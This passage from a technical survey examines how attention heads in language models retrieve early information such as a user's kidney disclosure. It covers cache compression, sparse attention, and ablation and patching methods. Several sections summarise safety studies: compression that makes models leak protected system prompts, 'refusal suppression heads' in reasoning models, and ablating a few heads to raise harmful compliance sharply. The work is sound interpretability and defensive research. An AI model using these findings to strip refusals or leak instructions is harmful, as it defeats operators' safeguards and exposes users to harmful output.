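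The models also failed some tests with no heads masked. When they answered with the wrong passage, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When they made something up, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input. In the kidney example, the first pattern would mean that the model retrieved something else, and the second that it retrieved nothing.

### What the copying test misses

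A good warning about ibuprofen doesn't have to repeat the user's disclosure. A head might attend to "severe kidney disease" and raise the logit of "avoid", yet have a retrieval score of zero because the word "avoid" isn't in the first message. Later studies score heads in other ways.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Head it could find in the kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Attending most to the token that the model is writing | One that repeats "kidney" in the warning |
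| Query focus | Attention from the question to the relevant passage | One that links "ibuprofen" to the first message |
| Context focus | Attention from the reply to the relevant passage | One that reads the first message while the model writes the warning |
| Contribution to the answer | Raising the right token's logit with content from the relevant passage | One that reads "kidney disease" and promotes "avoid" |

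Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, introduced the query-focus score. For a question $q$ and the set $D^*$ of tokens in the relevant passages, it is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} a^{h}_{ij}$$

where $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. This is the passage's attention mass, averaged over the question's tokens. Using 70 realistic questions about long chat histories, the researchers ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Only 8 of the top 32 were also among the top 32 for copying. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the copying heads did much less damage.

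They also used these heads to search the input, then gave the model only the passages the heads attended to most. On two tasks with inputs of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens, this improved results by over 10% compared with the full input. The heads had evidently attended to evidence that the model did not use well when given the full input. Some of the gain may come from the shorter input, since Du and colleagues found that length hurts performance even when a model can recite the evidence.

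The kidney disclosure and the ibuprofen question share no important words, so it matters whether such heads need matching words. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 16 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which they described as token-matching heads. A search tool built from such heads still beat keyword search by up to 24.2 points on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share no words with the hidden passage. Keyword search is easy to beat on this test because it has almost nothing to match. But at 8,000 tokens, the tool's score also did not differ significantly from that of the model reading the full text.

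### Comparing attention in right and wrong answers

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures attention while the model writes its answer. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They ranked the model's heads by how much attention each put on that document, and called the top-ranked ones contextual heads. Only 37 of the 672 heads put more than 10% of their attention on it on average.

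The analysis includes only questions the model could answer from the relevant document alone, to exclude those that were too hard for it. The table shows where the highest-ranked head attended.

| Part of the input | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 29.0% | 10.6% |
| Other 19 documents together | 43.7% | 61.2% |
| Most-attended of those 19 | 12.5% | 20.2% |
| Start of the input | 11.4% | 9.3% |

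This comparison includes successes as well as failures, unlike Han's attention maps. When the model answered wrongly, the head gave another document about twice as much attention as it gave the relevant one.

The researchers then changed attention directly with split-softmax, the method Li and colleagues had used to boost system prompts. Boosting attention to the relevant document in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model scored when given only that document. Suppressing it in the same heads lowered accuracy to 32%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the document. Boosting it in up to 20 random heads made almost no difference. So attention in these few heads affects whether the model uses the document.

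This boost requires knowing which document is relevant. To remove that requirement, the researchers trained two vectors for each head, one added to its queries and one to its keys, that increase attention to relevant text without it being identified first. Adding these "focus directions" to the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%. Adding them too strongly lowered accuracy, which fell to 3.1% at the strongest setting with 100 heads. The extra attention was drawn mainly from the start of the input, while attention to the irrelevant documents stayed the same or rose slightly.

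### Scoring what a head writes

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that two heads can attend to the same words and pass on different information. Their method, LOCOS, measures how much each head raises the logit of the correct answer. For a source position $j$ and correct token $y$, the contribution is

$$\phi_j = a_j \; u_y \cdot (W_O v_j)$$

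Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the value at that position, $W_O$ is the transformation the head applies before adding its output to the residual stream, and $u_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of $y$. A head's score is its contribution from the needle minus its average contribution from other stretches of text of the same length.

In their illustration, the answer is the name "Yuki" and the clue is "Eiffel Tower". One head puts 30% of its attention on the clue but adds nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another puts 8% there and raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3, so scoring heads by attention would select the wrong one.

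The researchers removed heads by replacing their queries with an average query, then ran NoLiMa. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads from Qwen3-8B reduced its score from 0.401 to zero. Removing the top 50 copying heads reduced it only to 0.292, and removing random heads barely changed it. The model's recall of facts from training and its arithmetic stayed close to normal.

A control that used the same calculation with attention weights alone did almost as well in some models. In Gemma 3 27B it did better than LOCOS, with the score falling to 0.118 after 20 removals, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Measuring what heads write makes the results more consistent across models, but attention weights contain much of the information.

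LOCOS would be harder to apply to a warning because the right token must be specified in advance, and a warning can start in many ways. It also measures only what a head adds directly to the logits, so it would give a low score to a head that brings "kidney disease" to the decision point for later layers to process.

### The active heads change from token to token

All these scores average over many examples. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead applied the copying test to each token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at any one step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at some point. Across two consecutive steps, the heads copying at both were only 28% of those copying at either.

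To see whether the momentary heads mattered, the researchers ran each step twice, first to identify the heads that were copying and then with those heads masked. Masking them lowered needle-test accuracy far more than masking the same average number of heads from a fixed ranking. The model compensated by activating other heads, including some from the top of that ranking, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20.

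The comparison favours the momentary heads, because the researchers selected them after seeing which ones attended to the right token. Even so, an investigator who watches a fixed list of 20 heads may miss the one that should have fetched the disclosure at the decision point.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) seems to contradict this. In the two Qwen3 models it tested, each head's retrieval score stayed much the same across documents, so one long text was enough to classify the heads. The results are compatible if a head's average is stable while its activity varies from token to token. A stable average helps identify which heads need access to distant text, but it is less useful for explaining a single decision.

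### Training a model through its retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model. Their method, RetMask, trains the model to prefer its normal response to each instruction over the response it gives with those heads masked.

On HELMET, a set of long-input tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking the same number of other heads instead gave 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. The largest relative improvements were in citing sources, from 3.09 to 5.25, and ranking passages, from 13.73 to 18.16. The training instructions averaged 64 tokens, so the model improved on long inputs without training on any.

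Qwen3-8B gained less, from 44.73 to 45.62, and masking random heads did slightly better at that length. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3's retrieval ability being less concentrated in a few heads. HELMET covers tasks such as recall, summarising and question answering, so the results don't show whether the training would make a model retrieve a standing rule or an old disclosure.

### Attention by region at the deciding token

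For safety, the most informative place to measure attention is the decision point. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured it there in cases where early information affects a decision that it shouldn't, which is the opposite of a propagation failure. They gave agents stored memories about a user's private life, then assigned an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

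Across eight models, memories like this shifted 38–83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. The researchers built the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates are weak evidence of how much drift occurs in ordinary use.

The researchers measured attention in Llama 3.3 70B. For each scenario, they wrote out the tool call up to the critical setting, so that the next token had to be the choice. They then divided the input into regions and compared how much attention each region received when the memories were biased and when they were neutral.

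| Region | Change in attention with biased memories |
|---|---|
| User memories | Up |
| Template tokens, which mark the start of the text and of each turn | Up |
| Tool description | Down |
| User's request | Down |
| Tool call so far | Down |

Some of the attention taken from the task therefore went to template tokens, which contain nothing about the task or the user. Among the memories, entries that shared words with the setting received the most attention. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the drift from 0.331 to 0.237, so shared words explain only part of the effect.

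The study's strongest causal evidence comes from changing the model's activations, not its attention. The researchers found the direction in the activations that corresponded to an explicit instruction to be hasty, cheap or careless, and moved the activations the opposite way at the deciding token. This restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The attention shift is consistent with that result, but the experiment doesn't show that the shift caused the wrong choices.

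The same method would work for the ibuprofen question. An investigator could write the reply up to "You should", then measure the attention on the first message, the recipes, the tax form, the contract, the question and the template tokens. They could then compare the results with those from the same conversation with hay fever in place of kidney disease.

However, averaging over heads could hide the result. Dabas and colleagues averaged over 2,560 heads (40 layers with 64 heads each). If one head moved half of its attention to the disclosure, the average would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. It would be better to report separately the heads that score highest on a retrieval test.

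### Sinks and values

Attention weights are a poor measure of how much information a head carries, because the effect of each position depends on its value vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.009 to the head's weighted sum. A weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.1, which is about 11 times as long.

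Such cases are common because of attention sinks, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes as tokens that attract very high attention despite carrying little meaning. The usual example is the marker at the start of the input. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that softmax makes a head distribute all of its attention even when it has nothing to contribute. The head adds almost nothing if it puts that attention on a token with a value close to zero.

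Some sinks do carry content. The same paper trained a small model on a task that required sharing one token's content with all positions, and the resulting sink had a value of normal size. In language models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that sink values are small but point slightly against those of ordinary words. *Contribution Weights* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sinks actively suppress information, based on an experiment that set the first token's value to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

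Attention to the sink, the first token, is not a reliable sign that retrieval has failed. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads attended to it when models made up answers. But in the 20-document test by Zhu and colleagues, the top five heads gave the sink similar attention in right and wrong answers, and the highest-ranked head gave it slightly less when the answer was wrong. The useful signal in that test was how the heads divided their attention between the relevant document and the others.

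A low attention weight on the first message is also inconclusive, because the disclosure may arrive by the relay path. Xiang found that the direct and relay parts of a prompt's influence partly cancel, so even a large contribution can have little effect. Attention measurements are most useful for choosing which heads to test by intervention.

### Whether the same heads carry prohibitions and risk signals

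Most searches for retrieval heads put neutral facts in the input and then ask the model for them. If the input instead contains a ban on emailing outsiders, the model has nothing to copy into its answer, and the user who later asks it to send a report won't mention the ban. The model has to form an attention query that matches the ban without that cue.

*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It ranked heads by how much they attended from the last token of the prompt to memories that an agent needed for its next step. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a few middle-layer heads stood out. The measure shows that heads can attend to memories useful for a decision, but it does not distinguish useful facts from prohibitions.

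The closest evidence for risk signals comes from safety classifiers. *LongGuard* tested heads on unsafe passages and found that safety training mainly strengthened heads the base model already used for retrieval. There seems to be no equivalent published study for prohibitions. The drift experiments show that a remark nobody asks about can influence a tool call, but they don't show whether retrieval heads carried the remark.

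To test this, an investigator could rank heads by how strongly they retrieve neutral facts, then mask the top ones in conversations that contain a ban. If violations rise much more than when random heads are masked, and the model still behaves normally in matched conversations without a ban, the heads probably carry both neutral facts and bans. If the model still obeys the ban but can no longer recite it, other heads or a relay must be involved.

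### When the cache drops the disclosure

Cache compression tests the same mechanism by removing what the heads read while leaving the heads intact. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 100 conversations of 30 rounds in which a user mentions facts such as a drug allergy in passing. They compressed Qwen2.5-7B's cache to 20% of its size before asking a question that required one of those facts.

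With the full cache, the model recalled the fact in 97% of cases. With each of the five compression methods tested, recall was 0% or 1%. One of these methods, SnapKV, keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most. It scored 83% when the question was already in the prompt during compression. Tests that include the question at that stage therefore greatly overstate what an assistant will remember when it has to compress the conversation before it sees the question.

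The researchers also traced why the allergy disappeared. The cache had about 161 blocks, and a 20% budget kept 32 of them. About 25 of those held the start of the text and the most recent messages, which left about seven for everything else. H2O, a method that ranks tokens by all the attention they have received so far, placed the allergy's blocks between 16th and 59th, above most of the conversation but too low to be kept. Recall with H2O rose to 43% with a 40% budget and to 96.5% with an 80% budget, which compresses the cache only a little.

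In 99% of the failures, the model responded with a request for the missing fact instead of inventing one. That is much safer than recommending a drug, though a busy user might not think to mention the allergy again.

### When the entries survive but the model can't use them

Keeping the right entries in the cache does not always preserve accuracy. In *PACE*, Chatterjee (2026) ran coding sessions of 100,000 tokens on Qwen3-8B with a cache that held only 2,048 tokens. A planner identified which early definitions later steps would need, and the cache kept 99.6% of those tokens. Accuracy still fell from 93% when the definition appeared 2,000 tokens earlier to 64% when it appeared 90,000 tokens earlier.

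Dilution can't easily explain this decline, because the gap between the position numbers of the definition and the question grew while the number of tokens competing for attention stayed about the same. When Chatterjee renumbered the remaining tokens so that none was more than 8,192 positions away, accuracy stayed at 97–100%. This supports Du and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell with distance even when the model could not attend to the filler.

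The original position numbers went above 40,960, the most Qwen3-8B normally handles, so the model needed an extension method, which may account for some of the loss. But renumbering with a limit of 40,960, which left gaps of about 24,000 positions, also gave worse results than the shorter limit.

In the main evaluation, keeping the planned tokens without renumbering them passed 63% of the checks, renumbering without the plan also passed 63%, and doing both passed 97%. Losing an entry and failing to use one that remains are therefore separate problems. The plan prevents the first problem only for the entries it includes, and it would include a remark about kidney disease only if someone had foreseen the ibuprofen question.

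### Compression and system-prompt rules

System prompts often contain several rules, and compression affects some more than others. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B a system prompt with a rule against revealing their instructions, followed by a task instruction such as a required format. They compressed only this system prompt, using five methods.

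The models generally kept following the task instruction, but many began to reveal their system prompts when asked, because the methods had removed more entries from the prohibition than from the instruction. When the order was reversed, performance on the task instruction fell quickly because it now lost more entries. At extreme compression, leaks became less common again because the models no longer had enough of the text to repeat.

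Removing an equal share of each instruction reduced the leaks with little loss in task performance, as did protecting hand-picked keywords. But equal removal isn't enough by itself. One method, K-Norm, removed similar shares from both instructions and still performed badly, apparently because it dropped the wrong words.

Refusals of harmful requests can survive compression that removes nearly all of the early text. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, placed 2,048 tokens of filler between the safety instructions and 200 harmful requests, then kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98% to 80.5% according to a keyword check, but a trained classifier measured 99% before compression and 99.5% after. A person reviewed 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and found that 51 were refusals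 the keyword check had missed because they were worded differently.

Removing the safety instructions made little difference to the classifier's results, so these refusals depended mainly on training and on the request itself, which was recent enough to be retained. The system prompt leaks, however, involved a rule that appeared only in the early text. As in Chen's experiments on summarised histories, an operator's rule is more easily lost than a norm the model learned in training.

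That protection has limits. On another set of harmful requests, the classifier's refusal rate fell from 97% to 92.5%, and *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that safety deteriorated when compression was severe. Safety can also fail even when every token is still in the cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested 11 models with the cache's numbers stored at lower precision. Safe behaviour broke down suddenly, at 6 bits in Qwen models and only at 2 bits in Gemma, and the change did not show up in perplexity.

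### When sparse attention never selects the disclosure

Some newer models keep the full cache, but at each step a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the attention heads read only the ones it selects. This is less drastic than eviction, because a token skipped at one step remains available at the next. But if the indexer skips the disclosure at the decision point, no head can read it directly at that step.

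In *You Only Index Once* (2026), selecting 2,048 tokens, one sixteenth of the input, captured about 80% of the full model's attention and changed the average prediction loss by at most about 0.006. But average loss barely reflects rare, important information. If a disclosure matters for one token in 10,000, and missing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005.

Indexers can find distant text when the question points to it. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) shows attention concentrated on a hidden needle after selection, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that long-input retrieval remained comparable when the model could choose its own blocks. In the two ordinary reasoning examples that *LISA* (2026) examined, most selected tokens were recent, and the distant ones included punctuation and attention sinks. None of these results involves a warning that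 the final question doesn't mention.

Sparse attention makes one part of the investigation easier because each selection is an explicit list of positions. If the disclosure's positions are missing from every layer's lists at the decision point, that point could not attend to the disclosure directly, so any influence must have come through a relay. If they are present, the investigator still has to find out whether a head used them.

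## Finding the responsible heads by ablation and patching

Attention weights and probe scores can identify candidate heads. To test whether the reply depends on those heads, an investigator has to change what they do and see whether the output changes.

### How the methods work

The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. Other versions multiply the output by a small number or spread the head's attention equally over all the text. If ablating a head makes the model recommend a dose instead of warning against it, the warning depended on that head. When the model already wrongly recommends the dose, ablation can instead find heads that suppress the warning, because removing them brings it back.

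Blocking attention is more selective. The investigator sets the attention scores between the decision point and the first message to $-\infty$, which the softmax turns into weights of zero, and the heads still attend to everything else. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) credits this method to Geva and colleagues (2023). Blocking attention in one layer may have little effect if the information gets past the block in the residual stream. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, therefore blocks attention in several neighbouring layers at once.

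Activation patching can target a single head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces a head's output at one position with its output from another prompt, the donor, and runs the rest of the model as usual. It uses two controls: a donor prompt with the same structure but different content, and an equal number of random heads from outside the suspected group.

A still narrower patch swaps only what the heads read from one passage. If $D$ is the set of tokens in the disclosure, the heads $h$ in one layer together add

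$$c = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \in D} a^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_O v^{h}_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) swaps this sum between two prompts to trace how negation words affect the last token. The swap changes both the attention weights and the values, so a successful patch does not reveal which of them mattered.

The residual stream is a sum, so a linear probe's score is also a sum. It includes a term $w \cdot o_h$ for each head, which is the head's output $o_h$ projected onto the probe's direction $w$. A large negative term means that the head's output lowers the score. Computing these terms changes nothing in the model, and later layers may transform the head's output, so the investigator still has to ablate the head to find out whether it affects the reply.

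### A patching experiment on the kidney disclosure

Suppose the model recommends a dose in the long run but warns in a short run, where the ibuprofen question comes straight after the disclosure. Let $m$ be the logit of a warning minus the logit of a dose at the decision point. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{long}}}{m_{\text{short}} - m_{\text{long}}}$$

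If $m$ is −2 on the long input and 3 on the short input, a patch that raises it from −2 to 1 recovers 60% of the difference.

Copying the whole residual stream after the last layer always recovers 100%, because the logits depend on nothing else. Patching individual heads in earlier layers is more informative. It also takes little compute at the decision point, because the keys and values of the earlier text stay the same and the system recomputes only one position.

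Patching in the first message's activations from the short run would have no effect. Information flows only forward, so those activations are the same in both runs, unless the software adjusts position encodings to the length of the input. Later text therefore can't be why a model fails to represent a disclosure at the start of a conversation. To test for that failure, the investigator needs a donor run with clearer wording, such as "I have severe kidney disease" in place of "my eGFR came back at 22".

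The table shows what each test should find if the information was lost in only one place.

| Test | Never represented | Not read | Outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about ibuprofen straight after the disclosure | Model still recommends the dose | Model warns | Model usually warns |
| Copy activations from a clearer disclosure into the first message | Warning returns | Little change | Little change |
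| Copy the first message's contribution at the decision point from the short run | Short run has no warning to copy | Warning returns if the direct path failed | Little change |
| Ablate heads that push towards the dose | No kidney warning | No kidney warning | Warning returns |

Each test also needs a version of the conversation that replaces kidney disease with hay fever. If ablating the same heads produces a warning there too, the model has become more cautious in general, and a warning in the kidney disease version is not evidence that it used the disclosure.

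The short run can't be used to test the relay path because it lacks the recipes in which a relay could form. The donor has to be a conversation that contains the same recipes and still ends in a warning. If the information was lost at the relay, copying the residual stream at "salt" from that donor should restore the warning.

### A refusal signal that collapses after reasoning

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a failure similar to the one in the last column of the table. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, some of which often complied with harmful requests. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations at the final token of each training sequence. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, and the probe was over 95% accurate on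 validation examples.

They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In the less safe models, the refusal score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models of the same families. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning just before the answer. In safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, the score fell little or not at all at that point, and sometimes rose. The fall was larger in deeper layers.

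To find the cause, the researchers gave each head a score at the closing tokens:

$$s_h = w \cdot \Delta h_h + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant, and $\Delta h_h$ is what the head adds to the residual stream when all other heads in its layer are set to zero. A small share of the heads strongly lowered the refusal score. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads.

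Ablating about 3% of the heads, or roughly 31 in a model with 1,024, brought harmful compliance below 10%. Without any intervention, two of the models gave harmful answers to 31–32% of plain harmful requests, and to 19% and 38% of requests disguised to get past safeguards. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the probe's score, but the researchers did not measure harmful compliance at that level because removing so many heads can make the model's text incoherent.

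The signal is actively suppressed rather than diluted. A diluted signal should fade as the reasoning gets longer, but this one lasted through the reasoning and then fell within a few tokens. Removing heads that had merely failed to attend to the request would not restore the refusal, so the suppression heads must have been writing something that worked against it.

The plateau is harder to interpret. The probe was trained only on final tokens, and all its refusal examples came from harmful requests, so it may partly detect harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that each is clearest at different tokens. The plateau could therefore mean that the model recognised the harm without ever preparing to refuse. Refusal might also take a different form at the closing tokens, which would lower the score even if the refusal signal were still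 present. But that would not explain why the safer models kept their scores at this point, or why ablation changed the answers.

Cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer also reduced the fall and led to more refusals. The heads may be picking up something in the reasoning, such as a plan for carrying out the request, that causes them to suppress refusal. Shorter reasoning also means fewer competing tokens, so this result alone would fit dilution too.

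The main ablation results cover only harmful requests and include no comparison with random heads. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a general increase in refusals, or from damaged answers that no longer count as harmful.

The researchers also used the fall to select training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, they chose the 700 with the largest gap between the plateau and the final score. Training on these 700 lowered harmful compliance with plain requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the full set lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%. The paper gives the share of data used as 1.7% in its abstract and 1.3% in its introduction. The results table supports the abstract's figure, since 700 is 1.75% of 40,000.

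### The first token of the reasoning

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied some of the same models but located the loss at the start of the reasoning. They compared each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family, using refusal directions taken from the chat model's heads. The two models had similar refusal signals while reading a harmful request, but at the first generated token the reasoning model's signal dropped sharply while the chat model's stayed high.

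Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", reduced harmful compliance from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8B model.

The two studies may describe different stages of one failure. Reasoning that starts with "Okay" may tend to develop a plan to comply, which the suppression heads then attend to at the end. But Yang and colleagues found that most reasoning began with words like "Okay" even when the model eventually refused, so the first token does not determine the outcome. The studies also used different refusal directions, and the direction a probe uses can affect where the refusal signal seems to be lost.

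Yang and colleagues then trained an artificial token to make answers safer. The token lowered the 8B model's harmful compliance from 37.3% to 2.2% when placed at the start of the reasoning, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. With a token trained the same way for the start of the user's prompt, harmful compliance was 41.9%. Safety information can therefore be much more effective at the start of the reasoning than at the start of the input, even when the prompt is short.

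### Which heads a refusal needs

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for heads that models need in order to refuse. They scored each head by how much ablating it changed the model's next-token probabilities for a harmful request:

$$\text{Ships}(h) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(p \,\Vert\, p_{-h}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $p_{-h}$ is the distribution without head $h$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Ablating the highest-scoring head for each request raised harmful compliance from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B Chat, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B.

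They also searched for heads that matter across a whole set of requests, building a group one head at a time according to how much removing each head changed the model's activations. Ablating a group of three raised Llama's harmful compliance to about 72%. The rate fell again with larger groups, partly because the model began to produce nonsense, which did not count as harmful.

The type of ablation made a large difference. Flattening the attention of heads chosen across a whole set of requests raised Llama's harmful compliance by 58 to 72 percentage points. Shrinking head outputs almost to zero raised it by at most 3 points, even with heads chosen separately for that method. The top 10 heads from the two methods overlapped little.

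Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the input and that flattening their attention prevents this. They suggest that redundancy protects the model when a head's output is removed. But refusals may not have needed these heads. A head with flattened attention still writes an average over the whole input to the residual stream, and that unusual signal could itself disrupt a refusal. The models' scores on ordinary question-answering tasks changed little, so the disruption would have to be fairly specific to refusals.

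All the test requests were short and had no surrounding context, so the harmful content was always close to the decision point. The heads that matter for such requests may not be the ones that retrieve a remark from 80,000 tokens earlier. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also finds that refusals depend on a few heads, which it ranks by their output along a refusal direction at the final token.

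It would help to know whether the same heads detect harm and produce the refusal when the input is long. Chu, Sun and Weng, in *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, distinguish detection heads, which respond strongly to harmful prompts, from refusal heads, which make the model more likely to refuse. If the detection heads still respond to a threat early in a long input but the refusal heads no longer do, the investigator can look for where the information is lost between them.

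### Backup heads and unnatural states

A head can contribute to an answer even if ablating it changes nothing, because the same information may also arrive by another route. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, information about a letter could reach the answer position directly from an image or through intermediate tokens. Blocking every head at the answer position from the image preserved 98.5% of answers, and blocking the intermediate tokens from the image preserved 96.4%. Blocking both the 32 main image-reading heads at the answer position and the intermediate tokens preserved only 2.6%.

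Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to alter roughly 3–10% of its heads to change one of its predictions, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads compensate by starting to attend to the same text. Freezing can therefore reveal a head's contribution that a normal ablation would miss.

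Patching can have the opposite problem and reveal a route that the model doesn't normally use. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They searched for the smallest sets of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". For most facts, they found at least one other set that worked, usually longer and deeper than the one the model normally uses. A patch that restores the kidney warning might likewise activate a backup route, so it doesn't prove that the model uses that route in successful conversations.

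Ablation can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training. A head that normally writes something at every token may never output anything like zero, and later layers may work badly when it does. For the kidney conversation, it is safer to replace the head's output with its output from the hay-fever version, which removes the information about kidneys but leaves a signal of a normal size and kind. Even then, the patched output comes from a different conversation than the rest of the model's activations, a combination that would not occur naturally.

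### Heads whose role does not transfer

If a head carries a particular piece of information, moving its output to another prompt should move that information too. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, argues that three other results are not enough to show that a head carries the disclosure: ablating the head eliminates the kidney warning, a probe can decode the disclosure from its output, and restoring that output brings the warning back.

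Quirke tested this on simple tasks, such as arithmetic and adding or subtracting times, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to time problems by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. One of these heads had most of its effect while the model processed the prompt. Restoring its normal output at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% for restoring it at the answer.

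Quirke then copied this head's output from a time-addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the output from a different subtraction problem raised it by 1.338. The head had therefore carried something broad about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Quirke's main comparison included eight heads or groups of heads that acted while the model was reading the prompt, and none of them passed this transfer test.

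The same test would work for the kidney disclosure. An investigator could copy a head's output from the kidney conversation into the hay-fever one and check whether a warning about ibuprofen appears. Copying the head's output from a conversation about a stomach ulcer would be a useful control, since an ulcer also calls for that warning. If both patches have the same effect, the head probably carries a general signal to warn rather than information about the kidney disease.

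A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one. Quirke's method transferred a known task signal into a prompt that did not specify the task, and raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. But the same signal could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. The method may therefore miss real signals when the receiving prompt already specifies the task. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, all with short prompts.

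An investigator can find a propagation failure without showing that the result transfers to other types of conversation. If restoring a head's output reliably brings back the warning in conversations of the same type, and the hay-fever control does not, the investigator has found a place where the failure can be repaired. Anyone building a general fix or monitor around that head would first need evidence of transfer, to show that the head has the same role elsewhere.

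### Raising attention while the model writes

If the heads find the right text but give it too little weight, giving it more weight should help. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of links. As the input grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at each step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% by attention, but the attention mass on that link fell sharply, which fits dilution.

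Their method, DySCO, repeats three operations for every token the model writes. It first runs the model only as far as the middle layers and averages the attention of selected retrieval heads. It then takes the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of that attention, up to 8,192 tokens. Finally, it adds $\ln \beta$ to the scores of those tokens in every head, where $\beta$ is greater than 1, and runs the whole model. If the selected tokens had an attention mass of $\pi$ in some head, their new mass is

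$$\pi' = \frac{\beta\pi}{\beta\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

With $\beta = 3$, for example, a mass of 10% becomes 25%. Xiang's boost for cancelling dilution requires someone to identify the important text in advance, but DySCO uses the model's attention to find it. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues sharpen attention only in selected heads of safety classifiers.

The table compares DySCO in Qwen3-8B with versions that used random heads or kept the first selection of tokens throughout.

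| Test | No change | DySCO | Random heads | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following, 16,000 tokens | 19% | 33% | 20% | 23% |
| LongBench v2, realistic long documents, 64,000 tokens | 43.4% | 51.2% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

Almost all of DySCO's gain on the path task depended on choosing retrieval heads, whereas random heads achieved nearly half of its gain on LongBench v2. On the path task at 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised the accuracy of complete paths from 1% to only 2% in this model, though a 32B model improved from 21% to 33%.

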